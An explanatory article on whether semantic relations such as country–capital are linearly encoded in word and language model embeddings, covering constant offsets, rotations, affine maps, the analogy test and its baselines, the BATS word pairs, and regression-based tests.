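# Linear representation of semantic relations in word and language model embeddings

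## What does it mean for a relation to be linear in an embedding space?

Linear representation of relations is the idea that a relation between words or entities, such as the one between a country and its capital, corresponds to one simple algebraic operation on the vectors a language model uses for those words. For capitals, a single operation would take the vector for France to the vector for Paris and the vector for Japan to the vector for Tokyo. Researchers built a learning method on this idea around 2000, it became famous in 2013 through work on word vectors, and since 2023 researchers have looked for the same regularity inside large language models. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) gives one reason for the interest, which is that linearly encoded information may be easier to use in a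 model's later computation and so may have more influence on its behaviour. But "linear" has several meanings in this literature, and a relation can be linear in one sense and not in another.

### Words as vectors

An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents a word, a token or a longer text inside a model. The simplest kind, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained GloVe vectors on about five billion words of English, with 300 numbers for each of the 301,949 words in the vocabulary.

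A language model also starts from a table. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each; *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an exercise for beginners in the study of model internals, gives the size of one such table as 50,000 tokens. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer l as

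x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a is the output of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of a small neural network that works on each token separately. The running total x is the token's hidden state, which depends on context. For example, "Davis" has a different hidden state after "Miles" than after "Jefferson".

After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with the unembedding, which has one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The better a token's vector matches the hidden state, the higher that token's score as the next one. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model that has learned which instrument Davis plays gives its highest score to "trumpet".

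A word has many vectors in a language model, and a relation could be linear for some choices of vectors but not others, so a claim of linearity is incomplete unless the vectors are specified. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) take the subject's vector from an intermediate layer, at the last token of its name, and the object's vector from the last layer. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues give the model one word at a time and average the final-layer vectors of its tokens.

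### Relations as sets of pairs

A relation is a set of ordered pairs, each made up of a subject followed by an object. For example, the relation "has as its capital" contains (France, Paris) and (Japan, Tokyo).

Relations differ in how many partners a word can have. Country and capital is one-to-one, except for the few countries with two capitals. Mother and child is one-to-many, since a mother can have several children but each child has one mother. Reversing a one-to-many relation makes it many-to-one. Person and nationality is roughly many-to-one, because many people share the nationality "American". Whole and part is many-to-many, since a car has an engine and wheels, and a boat may also have an engine.

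In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues sorted 1,345 relations from Freebase, a large database of facts, by the average number of partners on each side. They counted a side as "many" when the average reached 1.5. By this measure, 26.2 per cent of the relations were one-to-one, 22.7 per cent one-to-many, 28.3 per cent many-to-one and 22.8 per cent many-to-many. Some definitions of "linear" rule out three of these four types.

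### Four meanings of "linear"

Let s be the subject's vector, o the object's vector and d the number of entries in each. Trained vectors are noisy, so we don't expect the equations below to hold exactly. But the exact case shows which relations a given form could represent, provided that different words have different vectors.

The strictest meaning is a constant offset:

o = s + b

In every pair, adding the same vector b to the subject's vector s gives the object's vector o, so s + b = o. Bordes and colleagues based TransE, a method for filling gaps in databases of facts, on this equation, and trained the vectors so that o should be the nearest neighbour of s + b. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, proves that for some relations the equation forces different entities to have the same vector. If one subject has two objects, both objects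 equal s + b, so they have the same vector. If two subjects share an object, both subjects equal o − b, so they also have the same vector. For a symmetric relation such as marriage, s + b = o and o + b = s together give 2b = 0, so husband and wife have the same vector.

A rotation replaces the addition by a turn about the origin:

o = Qs

where Q is a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. In Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, the entries of the vectors are complex numbers, and the relation multiplies each entry by a number of modulus 1, o_i = s_i · r_i with r_i = e^(iθ_i), which turns that entry by its own angle θ_i. Marriage now causes no trouble. A half turn (r_i = −1) takes each spouse to the other, and a second half turn leads back. Inverse relations have opposite angles, and if one relation follows another the angles add. Two different subjects still cannot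 land on the same object, however, because a rotation never merges points. Nor is rotation simply a looser kind of offset. Put the whole numbers on a line and "plus one" is a constant offset that no rotation can reproduce, since it changes the length of the vectors.

Both forms are special cases of the affine map

o = Ws + b

in which W can be any d × d matrix. Setting W to the identity matrix gives the offset; setting W = Q and b = 0 gives the rotation. With b = 0 and W free, the map is linear in the strict sense of the textbooks. The difference between linear and affine is partly bookkeeping: as Bordes and colleagues point out, one can append an extra coordinate equal to 1 to every vector, and a larger matrix then does the work of b as well. The real gain over offset and rotation is that W can flatten some directions, so that Lincoln and Washington both arrive at "American". The formula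 still yields a single output for each subject. With a one-to-many relation it can at best land near several objects at once.

The loosest meaning drops the idea of computing the object from the subject:

Ls + Ro = 0

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues define a relation as linearly encoded if there are two matrices L and R such that Ls + Ro = 0 if and only if the subject s and object o are related. The equation must fail for unrelated pairs because otherwise L = R = 0 would satisfy the definition for any relation. They exclude that solution by requiring the squared length of Ls + Ro to be at least 1 for unrelated pairs. Choosing L = W and R = −I, where I is the identity matrix, recovers the linear map, with the extra coordinate accounting for b. Unlike the linear map, this definition also lets R remove differences among objects, so that all the children of one mother can satisfy the equation.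 Wang and colleagues use a restricted version in their method TransH, which removes the part of both vectors that lies along one direction chosen for each relation and applies a constant offset to what remains.

Even the implicit equation cannot represent every relation exactly. Suppose that (India, Hindi), (India, English) and (Ireland, English) all satisfy it exactly. The two Indian pairs imply that R gives the same result for Hindi and English, so (Ireland, Hindi) must also satisfy the equation, which is false. Two subjects that share one object must therefore share all their objects. The relation between mother and child meets this condition, but the one between country and language does not. For many-to-many relations in which subjects share some objects but not others, the equation can only be judged by how well it approximates the relation.

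A form of linearity with more adjustable numbers can fit word pairs more easily. For vectors of 300 entries, a constant offset has 300 adjustable numbers, an affine map has 90,300 and the implicit equation has 180,000. Fifty word pairs supply only 15,000 object coordinates, so a close affine fit to them is much less impressive than a close fit by a constant offset.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

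Two of the definitions conflict in a small example. The seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day 360/7 (about 51.43) degrees further round. The relation is "the day after", which is one-to-one.

| Day | Angle | Vector | Offset to the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.000, 0.000) | (−0.377, 0.782) |
| Tuesday | 51.43° | (0.623, 0.782) | (−0.846, 0.193) |
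| Wednesday | 102.86° | (−0.223, 0.975) | (−0.678, −0.541) |
| Thursday | 154.29° | (−0.901, 0.434) | (0.000, −0.868) |
| Friday | 205.71° | (−0.901, −0.434) | (0.678, −0.541) |
| Saturday | 257.14° | (−0.223, −0.975) | (0.846, 0.193) |
| Sunday | 308.57° | (0.623, −0.782) | (0.377, 0.782) |

The offsets all have the same length, 0.868, but they point in seven different directions and their average is zero. The single offset with the least squared error is therefore zero, which predicts that the day after Monday is Monday. No other arrangement of the days, in any number of dimensions, would allow a nonzero constant offset b, because adding b seven times must lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7b = 0 and b = 0.

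The rotation by one seventh of a turn maps every day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. Its matrix has the rows (0.623, −0.782) and (0.782, 0.623). Applied to Tuesday, it gives 0.623 × 0.623 − 0.782 × 0.782 = −0.223 for the first coordinate and 2 × 0.623 × 0.782 = 0.975 for the second, up to rounding, which is Wednesday. A rotation is an affine map, and every affine map fits the implicit equation, so "the day after" is linear under three of the definitions and fails only the strictest.

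### A linear relation and a concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is a different claim that often goes by a similar name. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), summarising the hypothesis's history, describes it as the claim that every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line and that the model's states are sums of a few such representations. This concerns single words or tokens. In a good example from *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a linear regression on a token's vector recovers the token's number of characters very cleanly, and moving from three characters to four means adding a step in a fixed direction. That regression outputs one number, whereas the map for a relation has to produce the object's whole vector from another whole vector.

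The claims coincide when a relation is a constant offset along a direction, as the step from king to queen would be if gender is a direction and the two words differ in nothing else. In other cases, one claim can hold without the other. A clean direction for token length doesn't provide a map from France to Paris. The weekday circle needs two dimensions, and no single direction puts the days in order, yet "the day after" is a linear relation on it. Engels and colleagues found such circles for weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B neighbouring days lie between 44 and 60 degrees apart and behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring.

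### Linear relational embedding

The weekday example has a direct precursor in Paccanaro and Hinton's technical report *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (2000; journal version 2001). They represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the two gives approximately the vector of the related concept. Their first test used the numbers 0 to 9 and operations such as "plus three", with the count returning to 0 after 9. One can solve this by hand by spacing the ten numbers evenly around a circle. "Plus three" is then a rotation of 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees.

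Their program learned such a solution from examples, fitting the vectors and matrices together. Minimising only the distance between prediction and answer would shrink everything to zero, much as L = R = 0 trivially solves the implicit equation. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximised the probability of the right answer against all the other concepts, treating concepts closer to the prediction as more probable. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the program completed all 90. It arranged the numbers in a circle, but not in counting order, which shows that a relation can be linear even when the layout looks scrambled. "Plus one" was a turn of about 108 degrees backwards and "plus three" a turn of about 36 degrees forwards. This works equally well because three backward turns of 108 degrees end in the same place as one forward turn of 36.

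Their other main test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 112 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Three dimensions were enough, and the program answered correctly on 12 facts held out of training. Colin has two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, which a single matrix cannot represent exactly. In one solution, multiplying Colin's vector by the "aunt" matrix gave a point 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret, while the next nearest person, Emma, was 3.06 away. A map with one output can therefore still be used for a one-to-many relation if the correct objects lie close together and we accept more than one neighbour as an answer.

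In this work, as in TransE and RotatE, the training procedure arranged the vectors to make the relations linear. Success shows that such an arrangement exists and that a program can learn it. Word2vec, GloVe and language models learn from running text, and nothing in their training requires linear relations, so it takes experiments to find out whether any appear. Hernandez and colleagues used the affine version of linear relational embedding to test this in transformers, the usual architecture of language models.

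### The BATS word pairs

Many of these experiments use the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. It has 40 relations in four groups of ten, with 50 word pairs for each relation. In an earlier and very popular test set from Google, two categories about capitals and countries made up 56.72 per cent of the questions about meaning, so a high average score could reflect little more than success on geography.

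| Group | Relations, with examples |
|---|---|
| Inflectional | regular plurals (student, students); plurals with a spelling change (wife, wives); comparatives (strong, stronger); superlatives (strong, strongest); six pairings of verb forms (follow, followed) |
| Derivational | words formed with -less, un-, -ly, over-, -ness, re-, -able, -er, -ation and -ment (life, lifeless; create, recreate) |
| Lexicographic | broader terms for animals (cat, feline) and for other things (plum, fruit); narrower terms (bag, pouch); substance (sea, water); membership (player, team); parts (car, engine); synonyms by intensity (cry, scream) and exact (sofa, couch); gradable antonyms (clean, dirty) and binary ones (up, down) |
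| Encyclopedic | capitals (Athens, Greece); languages (Bolivia, Spanish); counties of UK cities (York, Yorkshire); nationality (Lincoln, American); occupation (Lincoln, president); animals' young (cat, kitten), sounds (dog, bark) and shelters (fox, den); colours (blood, red); male and female (actor, actress) |

For the two grammatical groups, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech, then kept the most frequent pairs. They could not be as strict with the other two groups, because common words such as "dog" and "cat" are also listed as verbs. BATS accepts every correct answer when there are several, so both "mammal" and "canine" count as a broader term for "dog".

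Some types of relation have many more of these multiple answers than others. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues added 50 entries to each relation and counted every combination of a subject with one of its objects as a separate pair. The derivational relations had 124.7 pairs on average, the encyclopedic ones 177.2, and the lexicographic ones 965.1, with 1,988 in the largest. Comparing grammar with word meaning on BATS therefore also means, to a considerable degree, comparing nearly one-to-one relations with many-to-many ones. Testing language models also requires putting the pairs in sentences. Xia and Kalita wrote prompts for each relation that fit all its pairs and require the model to supply the object as the next word.

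## Does adding and subtracting word vectors recover relations?

The best-known evidence for linear relations is the equation king − man + woman ≈ queen. It concerns the strictest kind of linearity, a constant offset. If the same vector leads from man to woman and from king to queen, adding it to king should give queen. This is approximately true for some relations. But the usual way of scoring such equations also gives high scores to vectors that share no common offset, and researchers took several years to distinguish the two cases.

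In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths trace the idea to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that an analogy completes a parallelogram in a space of concepts and tested this on a few animal words. Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig revived the idea in 2013, when they found that the same arithmetic worked on vectors that a neural network had learned from text.

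### The analogy test

Each question consists of an example pair, with subject s′ and object o′, and a query subject s. The answer is the object o of s. In the famous case, s′ is man, o′ is woman and s is king. The test has four steps.

1. Compute x = s + (o′ − s′), which is king − man + woman in a different order.
2. Compare x with the vector v of every word in the vocabulary by the cosine of the angle between them, cos(x, v) = x·v / (|x||v|). The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
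3. Strike the three input words, here king, man and woman, off the list.
4. Take the word with the highest cosine. The question counts as solved only if that word is "queen".

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) built the test set that made this procedure a standard benchmark, usually called the Google set. It covers 14 relations, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. They made the questions by combining word pairs from lists, so 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. A synonym of the expected word counted as a mistake. Skip-gram, the version of word2vec that learns by predicting the words around a given word, solved 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. A recurrent neural network trained on the same 320 million words solved 9 and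 36 per cent. Random guessing would almost never succeed with a vocabulary of 82,000 words, so it was natural to read such scores as proof that the vectors contain constant offsets.

### What happens when the input words stay in

The result depends on the third step, which Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors without removing the input words from the list of candidates. The word nearest to x was the query itself in 93 per cent of cases and the example's object in another 5 per cent. On pairs such as boy and girl, accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 4 per cent. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the comparison with GloVe vectors on the 40 relations of BATS, and accuracy fell from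 26.1 per cent to 6.0 per cent.

A short calculation shows how closely two offsets must agree before the literal test can work. Suppose all word vectors have length 1. Write b′ = o′ − s′ for the example's offset and b = o − s for the offset that would lead from the query to its answer. The answer beats the query if x·o is greater than x·s, and putting in x = s + b′ turns this into

b′·b > 1 − s·o

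Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derive this condition in *Analogies minus analogy test* and find that word2vec offsets fall short of it on average. The right-hand side equals half the squared length of b. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 0.5, which means the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees, for the answer to rank above the query. Most pairs of offsets within a BATS relation have a small positive cosine.

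The exclusion rule has some justification, since a person who understands the question would not answer "king" either, as Linzen grants. But the rule builds part of that understanding into the test, so the score no longer measures only the geometry of the vectors. The rule can also lower the score. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", which is an input word, so the test cannot return it. Rogers and colleagues trace a sharp drop in accuracy to questions of this kind, which also occur among those about countries and their languages and about animals and their young.

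### A right answer from a useless offset

Once the query word is excluded from the candidate answers, its nearest neighbour has a good chance of being chosen whatever the offset is. For example, suppose a vocabulary has six words, all with vectors of length 1, and the task is to find the plural of "dog" using "car" and "cars" as the example pair.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with dog + (cars − car) |
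|---|---|---|
| dog | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.640 |
| dogs | (0.96, 0.28, 0.00) | 0.615 |
| cat | (0.80, −0.60, 0.00) | 0.512 |
| cars | (0.00, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.461 |
| tree | (0.28, −0.96, 0.00) | 0.179 |
| car | (0.00, 0.80, −0.60) | −0.461 |

The offset from "car" to "cars" is (0, 0, 1.2). The offset from "dog" to "dogs" is (−0.04, 0.28, 0), which is exactly perpendicular to it, so the car–cars offset contains no information about the plural of "dog". A random offset would give much the same result, because two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.06 in size.

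Adding the offset to dog gives x = (1, 0, 1.2), which has length 1.562. The closest word to x is "dog", but the test excludes "dog", "car" and "cars", so it returns "dogs" and counts that as a success. The offset lowers the cosines of dog, dogs, cat and tree by the same factor, so it can't change their order, and "dogs" comes next because it was already the closest other word to "dog". Subtracting the offset also gives "dogs".

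### Baselines that ignore the offset

Linzen measured how often this happens in real vectors. His simplest baseline ignores the example and returns the nearest neighbour of the query. Another ignores only the example's subject and returns the word closest to s + o′. He also reversed every question, going from "screaming" to "scream" instead of from "scream" to "screaming". If the offset were constant, the direction would make no difference. The figures are percentages of questions solved, with the input words excluded as answers, using word2vec vectors trained on contexts of up to five words on either side.

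| Relation | Offset test | Nearest neighbour of the query | Closest word to s + o′ | Offset test, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals (Athens, Greece) | 90 | 13 | 62 | 53 |
| All capitals (Abuja, Nigeria) | 77 | 17 | 37 | 57 |
| US cities (Chicago, Illinois) | 69 | 25 | 30 | 17 |
| Currencies (Algeria, dinar) | 13 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Nationalities (Albania, Albanian) | 88 | 29 | 69 | 97 |
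| Gender (boy, girl) | 78 | 31 | 37 | 82 |
| Plurals (banana, bananas) | 80 | 70 | 49 | 71 |
| Verb to -ing form (code, coding) | 66 | 52 | 37 | 71 |
| -ing form to past (dancing, danced) | 57 | 17 | 25 | 46 |
| Verb to third person (decrease, decreases) | 60 | 20 | 32 | 69 |
| Adjective to adverb (amazing, amazingly) | 33 | 22 | 14 | 23 |
| Comparatives (bad, worse) | 86 | 36 | 50 | 59 |
| Superlatives (bad, worst) | 59 | 3 | 19 | 43 |
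| Prefix un- (acceptable, unacceptable) | 38 | 17 | 12 | 36 |

Plurals are the clearest failure of the test. Adding the offset solves 80 per cent of them, but choosing the query's nearest neighbour, which requires no example, solves 70 per cent, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solves 45 per cent. A high score on plurals therefore mostly reflects how near plurals lie to their singulars. Adding the offset solves 59 per cent of superlatives, but the nearest neighbour is right only 3 per cent of the time, so the example must contribute a great deal.

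Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. Accuracy fell most for cities and states, from 69 per cent to 17, probably in large part because of the type of relation. Many cities share one state, and no constant offset can represent such a relation exactly. The reversed question also has several reasonable answers, but the test accepts only one. The 37-point drop for common capitals is harder to explain this way, because that relation is nearly one-to-one. Across the 14 relations, the change in offset test accuracy correlated with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), as one would expect if much of the score came from which words are already close together.

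Accounting for the baselines can also reverse a comparison between embeddings. Linzen trained one set of vectors on contexts of two words on either side and another on contexts of up to ten. The wider-context vectors solved more questions (58 per cent against 53), but they beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by only 33 points, while the narrower-context vectors beat it by 42. The narrower-context vectors therefore gave better evidence of consistent offsets.

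People seem to rely on nearness too. Peterson and colleagues collected human answers to analogy questions and found that the parallelogram predicted the most common answers fairly well, but a rule based only on which words are close better predicted the full distribution of answers.

### Success across the four groups of BATS

Scores on the Google set also overstated how well the method recovers relations in general. Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that solved 80.4 per cent of its questions but only 28.5 per cent of those in BATS. Rogers and colleagues, who used different GloVe vectors, break down accuracy by the four groups of relations.

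| BATS group | Solved, input words excluded (%) | Solved, input words allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 59.5 | 10.5 |
| Derivational | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Lexicographic | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.3 | 10.8 |

Inflection does best, as expected. Gladkova and colleagues were surprised that word formation did so badly, since adding -ness or -able looks about as regular as adding a plural -s. Accuracy also varied widely within each group of relations. With vectors made by compressing a table of word co-occurrence counts, it was 77 per cent for capitals and 71 per cent for regular plurals, but almost zero for words in -less, for animals and their shelters, and for members and their groups. The best lexicographic relation, binary antonyms such as up and down, reached 33 per cent. Wrong answers were often close to the query word. For example, with cherry and red as the example pair, the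 method would return "potatoes" as the colour of a potato.

Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosine between the query and its correct answer. With GloVe, accuracy was 1.3 per cent when that cosine was below 0.1, 17.3 per cent when it was between 0.4 and 0.5, 56.2 per cent between 0.6 and 0.7, and 85.5 per cent between 0.8 and 0.9. Accuracy with Word2vec also rose with the cosine. On this account, the method works for inflection because forms of one word occur in similar contexts and so have vectors that are close together, whereas "happy" and "happiness" have different grammatical roles and so have vectors that are further apart.

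The trend is strong, but it doesn't prove that offsets are irrelevant. If two words differ in only one respect, their vectors should be close and the difference between them should mostly reflect that respect, so a real constant offset would produce some of the same pattern. The figures also pool all 40 relations, and relations whose pairs are close may be more regular.

A second observation by Rogers and colleagues avoids this problem because it keeps the query and the answer fixed. They looked for the word that relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", then repeated the search with "tell" and "retell" and eight other pairs. Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The other nine pairs led to "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets must differ from verb to verb. The margins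 were small, though. With "tell" as the example, "betrothed" had a cosine of 0.51 and "remarry" had one of 0.49.

### The case for consistent offsets

None of this shows that offsets are mere noise. In Linzen's experiment the offset test beat both baselines for every one of the 14 relations, and for capitals, comparatives and superlatives by a wide margin. Fournier and colleagues make the general point that a bad test can't refute the thing it was meant to measure. They split the score of the right answer into three parts:

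x·o = s·o + b′·b + b′·s

The first part measures how close the query and its answer are, the second measures how well the two offsets agree, and the third is the same for every candidate answer. In word2vec vectors, the first part is on average the largest for BATS relations, and it is usually much larger than the second. The second part is still positive on average for all 40 relations.

They also correct Rogers and colleagues' explanation for the dominance of the query, which was that the offset is typically too short to move x far from it. For vectors of length 1, an offset is longer than the vectors themselves whenever the cosine between the two words is below 0.5, and by Rogers and colleagues' own count that holds for more than 60 per cent of the BATS questions. So x usually lands far from the query, in a region with no words nearby, and the query is still the closest word. The problem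 is that the directions of the offsets agree too loosely.

A variant of the test that compares only direction shows how loosely the offsets align. It picks the word v for which v − s is most nearly parallel to o′ − s′. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) report that this rule lowers GloVe's accuracy from 79.6 to 33.5 per cent on the Google set and from 28.1 to 7.5 per cent on BATS. Still, one right answer in three on the Google set, from a vocabulary of about 300,000 words, is far beyond chance, and nearness to the query can't explain it because the rule ignores distance.

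If each pair's offset is a common step plus a part specific to the two words, averaging over many pairs should make the common step clearer. Drozd and colleagues averaged over about 48 pairs at a time. GloVe's accuracy rose from 31.5 to 44.8 per cent on encyclopedic relations and from 59.9 to 68.8 per cent on inflection, but by only a percentage point or two on the derivational and lexicographic groups. We would expect this pattern if the encyclopedic and inflectional groups contain relations with a common step and the other two contain hardly any.

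Word vectors can contain information about a relation even when adding and subtracting them scores poorly. Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the objects of a relation, such as words in -ness, and combined its output with closeness to the query. This raised word2vec's accuracy on derivational relations from 11.2 to 45.6 per cent. The gain is only limited evidence for a linear relation, because a method can find the capital-like word nearest to "France" without any step that leads from countries to their own capitals. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) provides similarly limited evidence, because it finds regularities in diverse-looking offsets by assuming only that a flat boundary separates subjects from objects.

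Even agreement between offsets can arise in this way. If countries lie in one region and capitals in another, the offset from France to London will be roughly parallel to the one from China to Ottawa. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared correct pairs with mismatched ones like these, and concluded that several popular embeddings do encode relations from BATS as offsets. The same check later became important for language models.

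All these figures come from static embeddings, and they may not hold for the hidden states of a language model. Later researchers still use the BATS word pairs and still check what a score would be without the relation, but they have largely stopped estimating a relation from one example pair. Instead, they fit a map to many pairs and test it on held-out pairs. Fitting a map also lets them test for forms of linearity other than a constant offset.

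## How does regression from some embeddings to others test a relation?

Regression estimates a relation from many word pairs at once, rather than taking the offset from one pair, such as man and woman, and applying it to king. For example, researchers can fit a map that brings the vectors of forty countries as close as possible to the vectors of their capitals, then test it on ten other countries. Researchers also use regression on embeddings in two other ways, and a good fit means something different in each.

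| Design | Predicted vector | Predictors | What a good fit indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across pairs | the object, for every pair of a relation | the subject | one map leads from subjects to their objects |
| Within one word | a single word | a few related words | the word's vector is close to a mixture of theirs |
| Between models | a word in one model | the same word in another model | the two models arrange words in a similar way |

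Only the fit across pairs tests a relation directly.

### Fitting one map to many pairs

A linear map can capture some relations that a constant offset cannot. *Probabilistic Relation Induction in Vector Space Embeddings* (Bouraoui, Jameel and Schockaert, 2017) gives the example of matching wine with food. The vector for a country should resemble the one for its capital, so the same offset may connect different country-capital pairs. The vector for a wine need not resemble the vector for a food it goes with. But if the wine vectors encode sweetness and acidity, and the food vectors encode features such as meat or fish, a matrix could map one set of features to the other.

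Suppose there are n training pairs with subjects s_i and objects o_i. Least squares chooses the matrix W and the vector b that minimise

Σ_i |W s_i + b − o_i|²

The best b sends the average subject s̄ to the average object ō, so b = ō − W s̄. To find W, subtract s̄ from every subject and write the results as the rows of a matrix S, then do the same with the objects to get O. The solution is

Wᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹ SᵀO

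The inverse exists only if the training subjects vary in all d directions of the space, which requires at least d + 1 pairs. A BATS relation has 50 pairs, while word vectors often have 300 entries, so infinitely many maps fit the training pairs exactly. Other maps would fit exactly even if we shuffled the capitals among the countries, so a perfect fit to the training pairs is no evidence that the relation is linear.

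Ridge regression makes the answer unique by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, to the quantity to be minimised. The solution becomes

Wᵀ = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹ SᵀO

As λ grows, W shrinks towards zero and the map predicts the average object for every subject. If one instead fits the offsets o − s, a large λ makes the map predict the average offset for every subject, and W only adds corrections to that constant offset. One has to choose λ using the training pairs, because choosing the value that does best on the test pairs would inflate the score.

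Predicting the capital of France with the ridge formula is equivalent to writing France as a weighted sum of the training countries, with a penalty on large weights, and then applying the same weights to their capitals (all measured from the averages). If the weights place France halfway between Spain and Italy, the prediction lies halfway between Madrid and Rome. A country unlike any mixture of the training countries gets a prediction close to the average capital. Bouraoui and colleagues wanted their method to report low confidence in such cases.

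All pairs with the same subject should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise (car, engine) may be in the training set and (car, wheels) in the test set, and the map has already learned where to send "car". This matters most for the lexicographic relations of BATS, where a subject often has many objects, so a random split would leave few test subjects that are new to the map.

### A fit small enough to do by hand

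In the following example, the subject embeddings have two coordinates and the object embeddings have three. The third coordinate of every object is 3, which represents what the objects have in common, such as being a capital city. The regression is fitted to pairs A to D.

| Pair | Subject | Object | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1.1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.9, 3) | (0, −1, 3) |
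| C | (0, 1) | (−1, −0.1, 3) | (−1, 0, 3) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, −0.1, 3) | (1, 0, 3) |
| E (held out) | (−1, 2) | (−1.5, −2, 3) | (−2, −1, 3) |
| F (held out) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.9, 0.1, 3) | (0.6, 0.8, 3) |

The average training subject is zero and the average training object is (0, 0, 3), so b = (0, 0, 3). SᵀS is 2I, so each column of W is half the difference between two objects. The first column is (0, 1, 0), from A's object minus B's, and the second is (−1, 0, 0), from C's minus D's. The map rotates each subject by a quarter turn and adds 3 as the third coordinate. Ridge regression with λ = 2 would replace 2I with 4I and halve every entry of W, so the prediction for F would be (0.3, 0.4, 3).

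### Variance explained, cosine and rank

The variance explained compares the squared errors of the map with those of a constant guess, the average training object:

R² = 1 − Σ|o − ô|² / Σ|o − ō|²

where ô is the prediction. In the example it is 99 per cent on the training pairs (1 − 0.04/4.04) and 74 per cent on the held-out pairs (1 − 1.83/7.07). On held-out pairs it can be negative, when the map does worse than the constant guess.

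Many studies instead report the cosine between the prediction and the correct object, or the correct object's rank among all candidates, sorted by their cosine with the prediction. A prediction can be better by one measure and worse by the other. The cosine is 0.958 for E and 0.971 for F, so F's prediction is better by cosine. But among the six objects in the table, the correct one ranks first for E and only second for F, because F's prediction has a higher cosine, 0.978, with A's object.

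The cosines are all high because of the shared third coordinate. Even the average object, which does not depend on the subject, has a cosine of 0.957 with F's object. Subtracting the average from the predictions and objects removes the shared part and lowers the cosines to 0.89 for E and 0.68 for F, which agrees with the ranks.

The correct target can also rank first among the candidates when its cosine with the prediction is low. In *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues used least squares to fit a map from the input vectors of the language model Phi-2 to those of Gemma-3-4B-IT, using 80 per cent of the tokens that the two models share. On the remaining tokens, the average cosine between prediction and target was only 0.45, but the nearest of about 9,000 candidates was the right token 97 per cent of the time. With 2,560 dimensions, an error in a random direction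 is almost perpendicular to every candidate, so it lowers all the cosines by about the same factor and hardly changes their order.

The rank also depends on the list of candidates. Picking Paris out of 50 capitals is much easier than picking it out of a vocabulary of 300,000 words. Some lists also contain hubs, vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many predictions. Ridge regression makes this worse by pulling the predictions towards the average, where a central candidate is close to all of them. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, proved for a simple model of the data that fitting the map in the opposite direction reduces the number of hubs, and found higher accuracy in translating words and labelling images. For a relation, this would mean fitting a map from objects to subjects and choosing the object whose mapped vector is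 closest to the given subject.

### Learning from many pairs in word vectors

In 2016, Drozd and colleagues tested the averaged offset on two held-out pairs at a time. This method is a regression with W fixed as the identity matrix, since the average offset is the b that gives the smallest squared error. On Russian noun cases, its accuracy stopped improving at about 50 pairs, which is far too few to determine a full matrix.

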